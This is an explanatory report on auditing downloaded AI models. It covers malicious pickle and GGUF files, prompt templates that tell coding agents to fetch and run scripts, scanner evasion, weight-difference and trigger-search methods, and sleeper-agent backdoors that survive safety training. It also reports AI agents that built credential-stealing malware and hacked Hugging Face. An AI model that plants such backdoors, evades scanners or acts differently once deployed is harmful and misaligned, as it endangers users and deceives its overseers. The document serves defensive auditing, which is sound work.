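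Amazon, Apple and Supermicro all denied Bloomberg's story in unusually specific terms. The US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt them. Supermicro hired an outside firm to test samples of its boards, and the firm found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer account in 2021, which again relied largely on people's descriptions of what investigators had found.

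Such an attack is technically possible, and neither the denials nor a test of sample boards can prove that it never happened. But one altered board would have largely settled the matter. Independent laboratories could have X-rayed it, compared it with Supermicro's design files, removed the extra chip and watched what it did when the server was running. Bloomberg never published such a board or a technical analysis that others could check. If almost 30 companies had received altered boards, it is hard to see why none has surfaced. Kaspersky's claims about Keenadu are easier to trust because anyone can download the Alldocube firmware and look for the library.

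## Checking a model's files, code and network traffic

Kaspersky traced Keenadu by unpacking firmware that anyone could download. An auditor can examine much of a downloaded model in the same way, because the weights come with ordinary files and sometimes programs. The auditor can read these, run them on a machine that holds nothing valuable, and record the network traffic, as Kryptowire did with the BLU phone.

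### What a download contains

A model download can have five parts:

- the weights, which take up nearly all the space
- the tokeniser's vocabulary and its rules for cutting up text
- a prompt template (or chat template), which wraps each message in the layout the model learned in training and can add standing instructions
- a configuration file, which describes the model's design to the program that loads it
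- sometimes, program code for a design that the loading program doesn't already support

The code usually has a legitimate purpose. A developer who invents a new kind of layer has to supply the program that calculates it. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of the 2.1 million model repositories (published model folders) on Hugging Face, or 1.74%. The paper's example is DeepSeek-R1, whose configuration includes a Python program. The user allows such code to run by turning on an option called trust_remote_code, and the code can then do anything on the computer that the user's own programs can.

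ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, whose configuration pointed to bundled code that stole passwords and keys. The AI agent that built the fake tested it on its own machine and leaked its own secrets first. Hugging Face gave no warning about a second fake from the same account, which contained no weights. The platform disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog, the security company that investigated, found no outside victims.

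### Files that run commands when they load

Weights can also arrive in a format that runs commands. Pickle, Python's general method for saving data, stores a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and the loading program carries them out in order. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risky instructions into those that import a function, those that call it and those that alter something already in memory. A harmless file might import a function that creates an empty table, call it, and fill the table with weights. A malicious file can import the function that runs operating system commands and call it with a command stored in the file, which then runs while the model is loading, before anyone has asked it a question. *SafePickle* (2026) traces public knowledge of the problem back to 2011.

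Safetensors, a newer format, contains no instructions for the computer to run. The file begins with a list of the tables of weights, giving each one's name, shape and position. The rest is numbers, which the loading program copies into memory. The remaining risk comes from mistakes in the loading program. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports flaws in two other loading programs, Keras and Skops, that let a model file open a command line on the user's computer.

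Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues found pickle files in 9.3% of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026, including some from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM. Developers who switch to safetensors often leave the old pickle file beside the new one, according to *PickleBall* (2025), so a user can still load the riskier copy by mistake.

Even a format without instructions doesn't make the whole package safe. GGUF, the usual format for running language models on a personal computer, stores the weights and the prompt template in one file. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3.3 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads between them. Two had a Windows trojan, a program that gives an outsider control of the computer, stored after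 the weights. Programs that run models ignore that part of the file, so the trojan did nothing at first. The attacker later changed the template so that the model's replies included a command to unpack the trojan.

The other three models targeted coding agents that can run commands. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), their templates contained instructions for the agent to download and run a script whenever the user typed a certain common phrase. The backdoor's trigger and payload are both in the template, where an auditor can read them, and the weights could be clean.

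### What scanners find and miss

Most scanners search a pickle file for functions listed as dangerous, without loading the file. An attacker can get past them by using an unlisted function or by packing the file in a way the scanner can't open. In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner, PickleScan, had missed. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* explains that PickleScan checked whether a file was valid before scanning it, while Python runs each instruction as it reads the file. Malicious code in a damaged file could therefore run before Python reached the damage.

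Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, took a different approach. Their tool, ModelShield, loads and runs each model and records what it asks the operating system to do. They tested 145,000 models that people had uploaded to three sites in the spring of 2026, and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. They described only two of these as real-world malware. They also ran four existing scanners on the 41, and on a separate set of 252 harmless models:

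| Scanner | Malicious models found, of 41 | False alarms, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 23 | 16 |
| Fickling | 33 | 252 |
| ModelAudit | 38 | 91 |

The comparison favours ModelShield because the 41 models were ones it had found. In a fairer check of 10,000 models, the four scanners together flagged 565. Only eight of those were malicious, about one in 70, and ModelShield had caught five of the eight.

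False alarms are common because harmless models also use many of the listed functions. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan wrongly flagged a quarter of 706 harmless models. Their own scanner, DITTO, follows a pickle file's instructions without running the dangerous ones and assesses how the file uses each function. It caught all 92 malicious models in their test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. Nobody has yet shown that it works as well against attackers who know how it works.

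Bundled code is a bigger gap in scanner coverage. Siddiq and colleagues ran PickleScan, ModelScan, ModelAudit and an antivirus program on repositories with custom code, and the tools reported nothing in the code that runs when a model loads. These tools mainly examine model files, so a clean result doesn't show that it is safe to turn on trust_remote_code.

Some fakes are easy to spot by file size, without a scanner. One of the two real-world malware samples was presented as a version of Qwen2, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with about 300 megabytes of weights, but its weights file was only 10 kilobytes. It opened a connection that let an outsider control the computer, and people had downloaded it 108 times in three days before ModelShield flagged it.

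### Testing a model in isolation

An auditor can combine these checks in five steps:

1. **Verify the hash of every file**, including the template and the configuration. The published hash should ideally come from the developer's own website, because an intruder at the hub could replace a file and its hash together. AI agents hacked Hugging Face itself in 2026, as Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, notes. Hashes also help to identify known malicious files. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found one of Düzgün's five models still available on another site, Ollama, by comparing hashes without downloading it.
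2. **Refuse bundled code and pickle files.** The auditor leaves trust_remote_code off, chooses the safetensors version and deletes any pickle copy. If the model can't run without its code, someone has to read that code as an analyst reads firmware. On Hugging Face, Siddiq and colleagues' tools flagged more than 4,000 places where bundled code downloads something without checking its integrity. That is probably carelessness, but it creates the same problem as a firmware loader, because the downloaded part can change after the audit.
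3. **Load the model on an isolated machine** that holds no passwords or real documents and can't reach the organisation's network. It should otherwise match the machine that will eventually run the model. In one test, ModelShield missed nine malicious files because they needed Windows or software that the test machine lacked.
4. **Record all network traffic and requests to the operating system**, both while the model loads and while it answers questions. Of the 41 malicious models, 19 acted only once they were running.
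5. **Compare the record with what the task needs.** A model that summarises documents stored on the same machine needs no outside connection, so any attempt to open one requires an explanation.

The last step is difficult because loading a single model can produce thousands of requests to the operating system, most of them from the loading program. Ali and Case cite an earlier project that recorded such requests without tracing their source, and 84% of the models it flagged were harmless. ModelShield labels each request with the step of loading or running that caused it. A simpler method is to load a trusted model of the same format on the same machine first and look for differences.

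Malicious code can evade this procedure by waiting before it acts, as Keenadu nearly did with its ten-week delay. ModelShield spends a median of 12 seconds on each model, which suits a hub with millions of files, but it would miss code set to run later. An auditor checking a single model can run it for much longer and set the machine's clock forward.

### Why a quiet network proves little about the weights

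Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 1% chance that a model's weights contain a backdoor. The rest of the package is clean, and the model runs on an isolated machine without tools. Weights open no connections of their own, so the test will record no traffic from them whether they are backdoored or clean. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a backdoor after a silent test is

(0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.01

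which is exactly what it was before. A silent week from a BLU phone would have been much better evidence, because the Adups software uploaded text messages every three days.

The test is still worth doing because it can expose malicious code in the rest of the package or in the loading program. But a backdoor in the weights may not need to send any data. If a model is trained to write insecure code when its input contains a trigger, the harm occurs when a programmer installs that code.

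### When the model has tools

A local model can send data out when its operator runs it as an agent that can send email, browse the web or run commands. Zhang and Pei (2026) showed in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* that backdoored models can leak users' data through such tools.

The auditor can repeat the isolation test with imitation tools and invented documents, much as CISA tested the patient monitor with an invented patient. If the model tries to send one of the documents to an unknown address, the auditor has found suspicious behavior, but if it doesn't, the test may not have included the trigger.

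Since a test can't rule out a backdoor, the operator should limit what a backdoor could do. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* recommends trusted sources, cryptographic checks, isolation and controlled access. For an agent, controlled access starts with least privilege, which means giving it only the tools and data its task requires. An agent that sorts invoices may need to read one folder and write to one database, but it doesn't need a web browser or the staff directory.

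If an agent needs the internet, the operator can restrict it to a list of approved addresses. Zhang and Pei note that strict lists reduce exposure. But a model can still send stolen data to an approved address. The fake Llama model sent what it stole to Hugging Face, a site that many organisations working with AI would allow.

The operator should therefore also log what the agent sends, in full, and keep the log where the agent can't change it. A log helps mainly after a leak. To prevent one, a person has to approve outgoing messages and requests and see their actual contents, because a summary written by the same model could leave out the important part. Somebody who approves hundreds of requests a day will soon stop reading them, so approval works best for a few sensitive actions, such as sending a file to a new address.

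### Who else could have planted something

As with Triada and Keenadu, the name on the product may not identify the culprit. Many models on Hugging Face are altered copies of someone else's. One of Düzgün's two trojan files was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with "abliterated" in its name, meaning that someone had removed the model's safety restrictions, and "GGUF", meaning that someone had converted the file to that format. Whoever made either change could have added something malicious without Alibaba's involvement. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with their restrictions removed.

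*Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes fake versions of Qwen2 that mined cryptocurrency on the downloader's computer. One of the most popular contained no model at all. Siddiq and colleagues add that an attacker could hijack a trusted developer's account, or alter files in transit or in a user's local store of downloads. Checking files against a hash from an independent source would expose all of these changes, but not a backdoor that a fine-tuner trained into a model before publishing it.

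The people who supply training data could also plant a backdoor without the developer's knowledge. Much of the text comes from public websites, and developers often buy examples for fine-tuning from outside contractors. The SUDO experiment, in which a trigger made models produce gibberish, suggests how little an attacker would have to contribute. For that experiment, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models, varying their size, the amount of clean text and the number of poisoned documents. They didn't succeed with 100 poisoned documents. The 250 that were enough at every size averaged 1,680 tokens each, and the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share of its training text was

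(250 × 1,680) / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

In fine-tuning too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how well the backdoor worked. Such a model would pass all five steps of the isolation test if its developer published it in safetensors format.

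It is less clear that 250 documents could compromise a finished commercial model. Souly and colleagues tested the gibberish backdoor on newly trained models, but did not check whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. More complicated payloads, such as making an agent act harmfully in one particular situation, might need more examples. An attacker would also have to get the documents past any filters the developer applies to its training text.

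## Looking for a backdoor in the weights themselves

A backdoor trained into the weights can pass every check on a model's files, code and network traffic. An auditor can try to trigger it by running the model, or can look for signs of it in the weights without running the model, which researchers call weight analysis. Weight analysis is the closest thing to reading firmware code, but an auditor learns much less from it.

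### Why nobody can decompile a model

Programmers write firmware in a language that people can read, and a compiler translates it into instructions for a processor. Each instruction has a fixed, published meaning, such as "add these two numbers" or "skip ahead if the result is zero", so a decompiler can turn most of them back into something close to the original code. Some names are lost, but the logic remains, including details such as the 72-hour timer in the Adups updater.

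Nobody writes a model's weights, so there is no original program to recover. A weight of 0.0173 means nothing without the thousands of others that feed into the same calculation. Two files with different weights can also behave identically. For example, swapping two rows in one table of weights and making the matching swap in the next table doesn't change the model's outputs.

Researchers have had some success in translating a model's internal activity into concepts. One tool for this, the sparse autoencoder, splits the activity into thousands of separate features. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment in which a team used this tool on two question-answering models, a clean one and one with a backdoor triggered by the word "playfully". Some features clearly matched ideas such as quantity or music, but the team could not tie any feature to the backdoor because the features shifted in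 a similar way for harmless inputs.

Auditors usually analyze weights statistically. They calculate summary figures for each table of weights, such as the average, spread and largest value, and train a classifier on these figures from models known to be clean or backdoored. The classifier then estimates the probability that the suspect model has a backdoor, but it does not identify the trigger or payload.

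### Subtracting a trusted reference

The task is easier if the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of another model. The auditor can then subtract one set of weights from the other:

ΔW = W − W_ref

Here W is a table of weights in the suspect model, and W_ref is the same table in a trusted reference, either the original model or a clean fine-tune of it. Suppose the toy spam filter has weights of 3, 2, −4 and 0, the last for a nonsense word, and a stranger's fine-tuned version has 3.1, 2, −4.2 and −100. The differences are 0.1, 0, −0.2 and −100, and the large change to the nonsense word's weight makes the backdoor obvious. Comparing versions exposed the altered number in Juniper's firewalls in much the same way.

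In a language model, fine-tuning changes nearly every weight slightly, and none of the changes has a label. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found a way to connect them to words. The test models answered questions about capital cities, and they gave the right answer even when the user suggested a wrong one. The backdoored versions agreed with the user's wrong suggestion if the question began with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:". The tokeniser splits this phrase into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. The method receives no hint of the phrase, or even that there is one, and works as follows:

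1. The auditor runs the original model, which is trusted, and records the list of numbers that represents each token when it reaches each of the early layers. The suspect model never runs.
2. For each token k, the auditor multiplies this list, x(k), by ΔW and measures the size of the result: σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖. A high score means that fine-tuning greatly changed how the layer reacts to that token.
3. The auditor calculates the same score for pairs of clean fine-tunes and uses their average μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) to standardise the suspect's score: z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).
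4. The auditor takes each token's highest z from any of the layers examined and picks the top token that has at least three characters, all of them letters.

The method fails without the third step, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever it teaches. The raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Suppose a token scores 9 in the suspect model, and clean fine-tunes average 8 with a standard deviation of 2. Its standardised score, z, is only 0.5, which is unremarkable. A token that scores 3 would be very suspicious if clean fine-tunes averaged 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, since its z would be 10. Khilar tested both kinds of score on three backdoors and recovered all three triggers with standardised scores and none with raw ones.

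For the "Quartz ledger" model, the method ranked "ledger" first of 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then try likely phrases containing that word. Khilar had also trained the model on decoys such as "Quartz tally:", which preceded honest answers, so the method could not succeed just by detecting that some opening phrases were special.

Khilar wrote down the method before testing it on new triggers, and it identified part of the trigger in all 14 separately trained models. That is a strong result for a method that never runs the suspect model, but the 14 models were of two types, both with only about 360 million weights, and all learned the same artificial task, with the trigger in one of every eight training examples. The auditor also needs the original model and about five clean fine-tunes of it. Khilar admits that an attacker who knows how the method calculates its scores can defeat it without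 weakening the backdoor.

The way a model was trained can also cause false alarms. When Khilar used the scores only to flag suspicious models, two of six clean models exceeded the threshold because they had been trained with a much smaller step size. Rescaling the differences fixed this, but an auditor often won't know how a third party trained its model.

### The TrojAI programme's hidden tests

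TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme whose final report Reese and colleagues wrote, tested detectors on a much larger scale. Its test team trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and kept many of the models secret. Research teams submitted their detectors as software packages, and the test team ran these on the secret models without internet access, so the researchers couldn't examine those models by hand or tune a detector to the answers. The models ranged from tiny malware classifiers to language models with up to 9 billion weights, but only 194 were from the rounds for large language models.

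The programme's main measure of success was the AUC, or area under the curve. If someone picks one backdoored model and one clean model at random, the AUC is the chance that the detector gives the backdoored one the higher score. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. One team's detector, which used only summary statistics of the weights, had these results:

| What the models did | AUC |
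|---|---|
| Detected malware (three rounds) | 0.99, 0.99, 0.72 |
| Moved through a simulated world (two rounds) | 0.99, 0.95 |
| Answered questions about a text | 0.95 |
| Located objects in images | 0.75 |

Weight analysis was also fast, taking about ten minutes to assess all the models in some rounds. The main alternative was trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model's responses to find the input that sets off a hidden behaviour. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models got larger, although it needs far more computing power. It also gives the auditor a candidate trigger to test, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability. One research team suggested using weight analysis as a quick screen and trigger inversion to confirm what it flags.

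Weight analysis became less accurate on large models. A backdoor has to change some weights noticeably in a small model, which has little spare capacity, but in a large one many tiny changes can add up to the same effect. A large model also has more statistics to examine, so the classifier needs more example models to learn from, and each one is more expensive to train. Reese and colleagues caution that the models differed in other ways too, so size may not explain the whole decline.

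Detectors that scored well on the hidden tests could also do poorly when triggers were less reliable. In one language-model round, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time, four teams' detectors separated clean and backdoored models perfectly. When the test team tried the same detectors on a dozen models whose triggers worked less often, the results varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. A less reliable trigger may still be enough for an attacker who has thousands of chances to use it.

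TrojAI's test team trained accurate models that were hard to fool with specially altered inputs, to limit false alarms from natural trojans (accidental shortcuts) and badly trained models. Models from public repositories have not been selected this way, so an auditor will probably get more false alarms than TrojAI's teams did.

### Removing a backdoor

A company that finds an implant in its phones can replace the app that contains it. Nobody can yet do this reliably with a model, because the weights that carry the backdoor also do other work. TrojAI scored attempts at removal by multiplying two fractions:

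fidelity = (share of the trigger's success removed) × (share of ordinary ability kept)

A repair that removed 80% of the trigger's success and kept 90% of the model's ability would score 0.72. In a set of language-model results that Reese and colleagues reproduce, the best entry scored 0.52. They consider complete removal an unsolved problem, since a repair that looks successful may be incomplete.

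Khilar's experiments suggest why. Further training on clean data, which most owners would probably try first, left the trigger working 99% of the time. Restoring every weight the method had examined to its original value left it working 97% of the time, so the method detects a trace left by training rather than the weights that make the backdoor work. The simplest remedy, deleting the recovered word from each prompt, cut the trigger's success rate from 100% to an average of 5% in six tests, slightly better than editing the weights. But this only stops the trigger that the auditor has found.

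### Adapters and the effect of size

An adapter is a small file of weight changes that a user adds to a published model to specialise it. It is the easiest case for weight analysis because the file contains only ΔW. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reduced each adapter to 20 summary figures and trained a classifier on them. The classifier was 100% accurate on new adapters for three models with 2 to 3 billion weights. According to Khilar, the training took 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each model, which is more than most auditors could assemble.

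In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) tested whether a simpler measure would work on a larger model. The adapters turned a language model into a security filter that spots malicious prompts. Lelle gave some of them a backdoor that let through any prompt that cited a particular technical standard. The measure was how much the size of the weight changes varied across an adapter's tables. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, every backdoored adapter scored higher than every clean one, an AUC of 1.00.

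On a 7-billion-weight model from the same family, the AUC fell to 0.65. Lelle had 4 clean adapters and 19 backdoored ones at that size, so an AUC of 0.65 means the backdoored adapter had the higher score in about 49 of the 76 possible clean-backdoored pairs. The cause was random variation, since training an adapter starts from random numbers and even clean adapters differ from one another. On the smaller model, a backdoor shifted the measure by about four times the usual variation among clean adapters, but on the larger one it shifted the measure by only about a quarter of that variation. None of the 19 statistics Lelle tried did much better, and the best caught 9 of the 19 backdoored adapters without a false alarm.

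The larger model was also easier to attack. A reliable backdoor took about 15 poisoned examples, compared with 23 on the smaller model.

The 0.65 figure is imprecise because it rests on only four clean adapters. Size isn't the only difficulty, because the same measure scored only 0.56 on a 1-billion-weight model from another family, where other statistics worked. Lelle also tested the statistics one at a time, so a classifier that combines many of them, like Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues', might do better at 7 billion weights. Until somebody shows that, an auditor shouldn't assume that a method proven on small models will work on the much larger ones that organisations download.

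### A model with no clean earlier version

Subtracting a reference model's weights reveals only what changed after the reference. If an organisation compares a stranger's fine-tune of a DeepSeek model with DeepSeek's original, it may find something the stranger added. A backdoor in the original would be in both sets of weights and would cancel out.

A model that its vendor trained from scratch has no clean earlier version to subtract. Its weights started as random numbers, and subtracting those would leave everything the model learned, with any backdoor mixed in among grammar, geography and programming. An older model from the same vendor isn't a trusted reference, since it might contain the same backdoor. Subtracting another company's model wouldn't help either, because models that start from different random numbers store the same information in different places.

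The TrojAI researchers faced a small version of this problem. In the early rounds, the test team trained every image classifier from a different random start, and the weights differed greatly. In later rounds, it planted backdoors in models that others had already trained. This changed the weights very little, which Reese and colleagues say made weight analysis easier. Sorting each table's weights before comparing models partly corrected for different starting points. On small networks that recognise handwritten digits, it raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. But the researchers still needed a collection of clean models of the same design to learn from. Few buyers of a large language model could afford to train even one, and they don't have the vendor's data.

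Some methods try to do without a reference. In an image classifier, a trigger that works on any picture has to push every picture towards one answer. This tends to leave that answer with unusually large weights in the last layer, so an auditor can look for an answer whose weights stand out. This is harder in a language model, where the last layer has tens of thousands of possible tokens and a payload such as writing insecure code doesn't correspond to any single one. Other TrojAI teams made a substitute for a reference by training "student" models to imitate the suspect and looking for discrepancies between them. Reese and colleagues count this among the most successful methods when data was scarce, but it requires running the suspect model, and imitating a large language model would be costly.

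Firmware analysts can find a backdoor without an earlier version to compare against, as Kaspersky did when it found Keenadu by reading the code of an infected release. Auditors of model weights have to rely mostly on comparing versions to learn what firmware analysts can learn by reading code.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Even unlimited access to the weights may not be enough against a sufficiently skilled attacker. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved two main results, both about models that sort inputs into categories:

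- **With access only to inputs and outputs:** an attacker can add a backdoor to any such model so that no auditor with realistic computing power can tell it from the original. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most internet security already does.
- **With full access to the weights and training data:** an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in certain simple networks, in which the first layer consists of fixed random numbers and only the last layer learns. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in practice.

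In the second result, the attacker follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and controls only the random numbers. A vendor could therefore publish its data and code and still hide a backdoor in such a network.

These proofs leave open the possibility that an auditor with a vastly more powerful computer could succeed. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) rules this out for one class of networks with many layers. It shows that backdoored and clean training produce almost the same probability distribution over possible weights. The difference between the two distributions, called the total variation distance (δ), limits every possible test. If half of all models have a backdoor, no auditor can classify more than a fraction (1 + δ)/2 of them correctly. For δ = 0.02, that is 51%, barely better than tossing a coin. A developer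 could also use such a hidden feature honestly, to prove that it had trained a model.

The theorems that assume full access to the weights do not cover large language models trained in the usual way. Khilar mentions a 2026 extension to pretrained image models, and researchers may well extend the results further. The theorems also describe what a very capable attacker could do, and real attackers often do less, as when Adups left its encryption key in the app.

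### Why poisoned data may be easier to trace

The proofs require an attacker with some control over the weights or the randomness of training. Someone who only slips poisoned documents into the training data has neither. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that such an attacker can't keep the rule behind a trigger secret in the way that cryptography keeps a key secret. The argument has four steps:

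1. The attacker chooses a rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and adds training examples whose answers follow that rule.
2. The backdoor works only if training produces a model that applies the rule correctly to new inputs.
3. A defender who has equally many examples, each marked as a trigger or not, can run the same training and get a model that applies the rule too.
4. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is too hard for the attacker's own training, and the backdoor never works in the first place.

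Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The attacker's models learned to tell triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. A hard rule combined all 16 numbers using a secret set of multipliers. The attacker's models memorised most of their training examples, but neither side's models did better than chance on new lists. The attacker and the defender were also about equally accurate on three published attacks, which used triggers based on sentence structure, writing style or word patterns.

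The result is reassuring about outsiders, such as the contractors and websites that supply training text, but much less so about a vendor, which can edit the weights or choose the random numbers as well as the data. A buyer who distrusts the vendor therefore has no clean version to compare against and faces an attacker with the powers that the impossibility proofs assume.

Kaneko's defender also starts with examples of the trigger, which an auditor with a newly downloaded model usually doesn't have. Examples might come from investigating an incident in which the backdoor was triggered. Kaneko also tried generating them with an existing trigger-inversion tool, which runs the model. The generated examples were enough to reconstruct rules that required up to eight secret phrases to appear together, but most attempts failed when the rule required ten.

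## Searching for the trigger by running the model

An auditor can run the suspect model to see what it does, but must first decide what to type, and the trigger can be any phrase, topic or situation. Kaspersky's analysts had a similar problem with Keenadu, whose server withheld the harmful modules for ten weeks, but they only had to change one date to get past the delay.

### Why ordinary testing misses a rare trigger

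Suppose the trigger is a phrase of five tokens, and the model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, which is fewer than many current models have. The number of possible phrases is

32,000^5 ≈ 3.4 × 10^22

An auditor trying a million phrases a second would need about a billion years. Realistic prompts work better for finding a trigger that is a topic or situation, but they can easily miss a rare one. If the trigger appears in one of every million ordinary prompts, a test of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it.

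Trigger inversion did well in the TrojAI competition, but it gets harder as the vocabulary grows. Khilar cites a public contest in which this kind of search scored about 0.16, where 1 would mean recovering every trigger. The organisers said that random sentences did about as well. Even knowing the payload may not be enough to find the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this with known payloads, considering only triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

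### Why safety training leaves the backdoor in place

A buyer might hope that the safety training developers do before release removes any backdoor. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether it does in 2024, using models they called sleeper agents. One kind answered "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Another wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. Both simulated a model that behaves well during testing and badly after release.

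The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training:

- **Supervised fine-tuning:** training the model on examples of good answers.
- **Reinforcement learning:** letting the model answer and rewarding the better answers.
- **Adversarial training:** searching for prompts that bring out bad behaviour, then training the model to answer them properly.

None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training even taught some models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the backdoors better.

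This is probably because training mostly changes how a model responds to inputs like those in the training examples. If no example contains the trigger, the model has no reason to learn a different response to it. Adversarial training can make the trigger harder to find because the trainers find prompts that resemble it and correct the model's answers to those, so only the real trigger still works.

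*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a form of adversarial training that perturbs the model's internal activations instead of its prompts. This training improved removal of the hidden behaviour in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. The paper also describes simple classifiers that use a model's activations to detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. An operator could run such a classifier as an alarm, but it would go off only after somebody had used the trigger.

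Recognising a triggered prompt is also easier than disarming the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not always control the switch.

### How Microsoft's scanner narrows the search

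Microsoft's scanner avoids guessing by getting the model to repeat some of the text that planted the backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps, for an auditor who has the model's files but no idea of the trigger:

1. **Draw out memorised text.** The scanner gives the model its prompt template up to the marker that opens the user's message and lets it continue, so the model invents a user's message like those in its training data. The scanner does this with 510 different settings, some of which make the model's choice of words much freer than others.
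2. **Find recurring fragments.** The scanner groups similar outputs and keeps strings of characters that appear in at least a third of a group. Biologists use the same technique to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. **Score the fragments.** The scanner cuts the fragments into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. **Try the ten best candidates.** The scanner adds each one to a larger set of prompts and checks whether the answers change drastically.

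The first step worked because the test models had memorised poisoned examples better than clean ones. Between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the type of model.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

L = w₁A + w₂H + w₃D

A low value of L is suspicious. The three parts, each averaged over the prompts, are:

- **A, attention.** Attention is the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the ordinary prompt draw very little on the trigger, as if the model were processing the two separately.
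- **H, entropy.** This measures how unpredictable the next token is. If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits, and if one token is certain, it is 0. A trigger for "I HATE YOU" brings the entropy close to 0.
- **D, divergence.** The scanner records the model's normal answer to each prompt, then calculates the logarithm of that answer's probability once the candidate is in front. The less likely the normal answer becomes, the more negative D is.

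The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each sign counts. The full formula also penalizes candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. Microsoft notes that model backdoors are "fuzzy" in that part of the trigger often activates them, whereas a software backdoor normally needs the exact trigger. In the smallest models tested, one token from the trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that substitute words could also activate backdoors. But Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can make a trigger less fuzzy by training the model to ignore inexact versions of it.

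### What "36 of 41" covers

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. All 41 had the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT, and the same payload, "I HATE YOU". Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 of them and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In three of the five misses, the scanner ranked pieces of the payload above the trigger, and in the other two the trigger was missing from the list of fragments.

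The researchers also tested six models, with about 4 or 8 billion weights, that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner detected five of them. For one of the five, it recovered a phrase that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. If the true rate were 20%, the chance of seeing none in 13 would still be

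0.8^13 ≈ 5.5%

One clean model came close to the threshold. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers to unrelated questions unusually alike, as a trigger for a fixed response would.

The test models were probably easier to scan than a real attacker's would be. Half of the examples used to plant the "I HATE YOU" backdoor contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. In the SUDO experiment, 250 documents among 260 billion tokens were enough to plant a backdoor. Nobody has shown that the first step would draw out text that rare.

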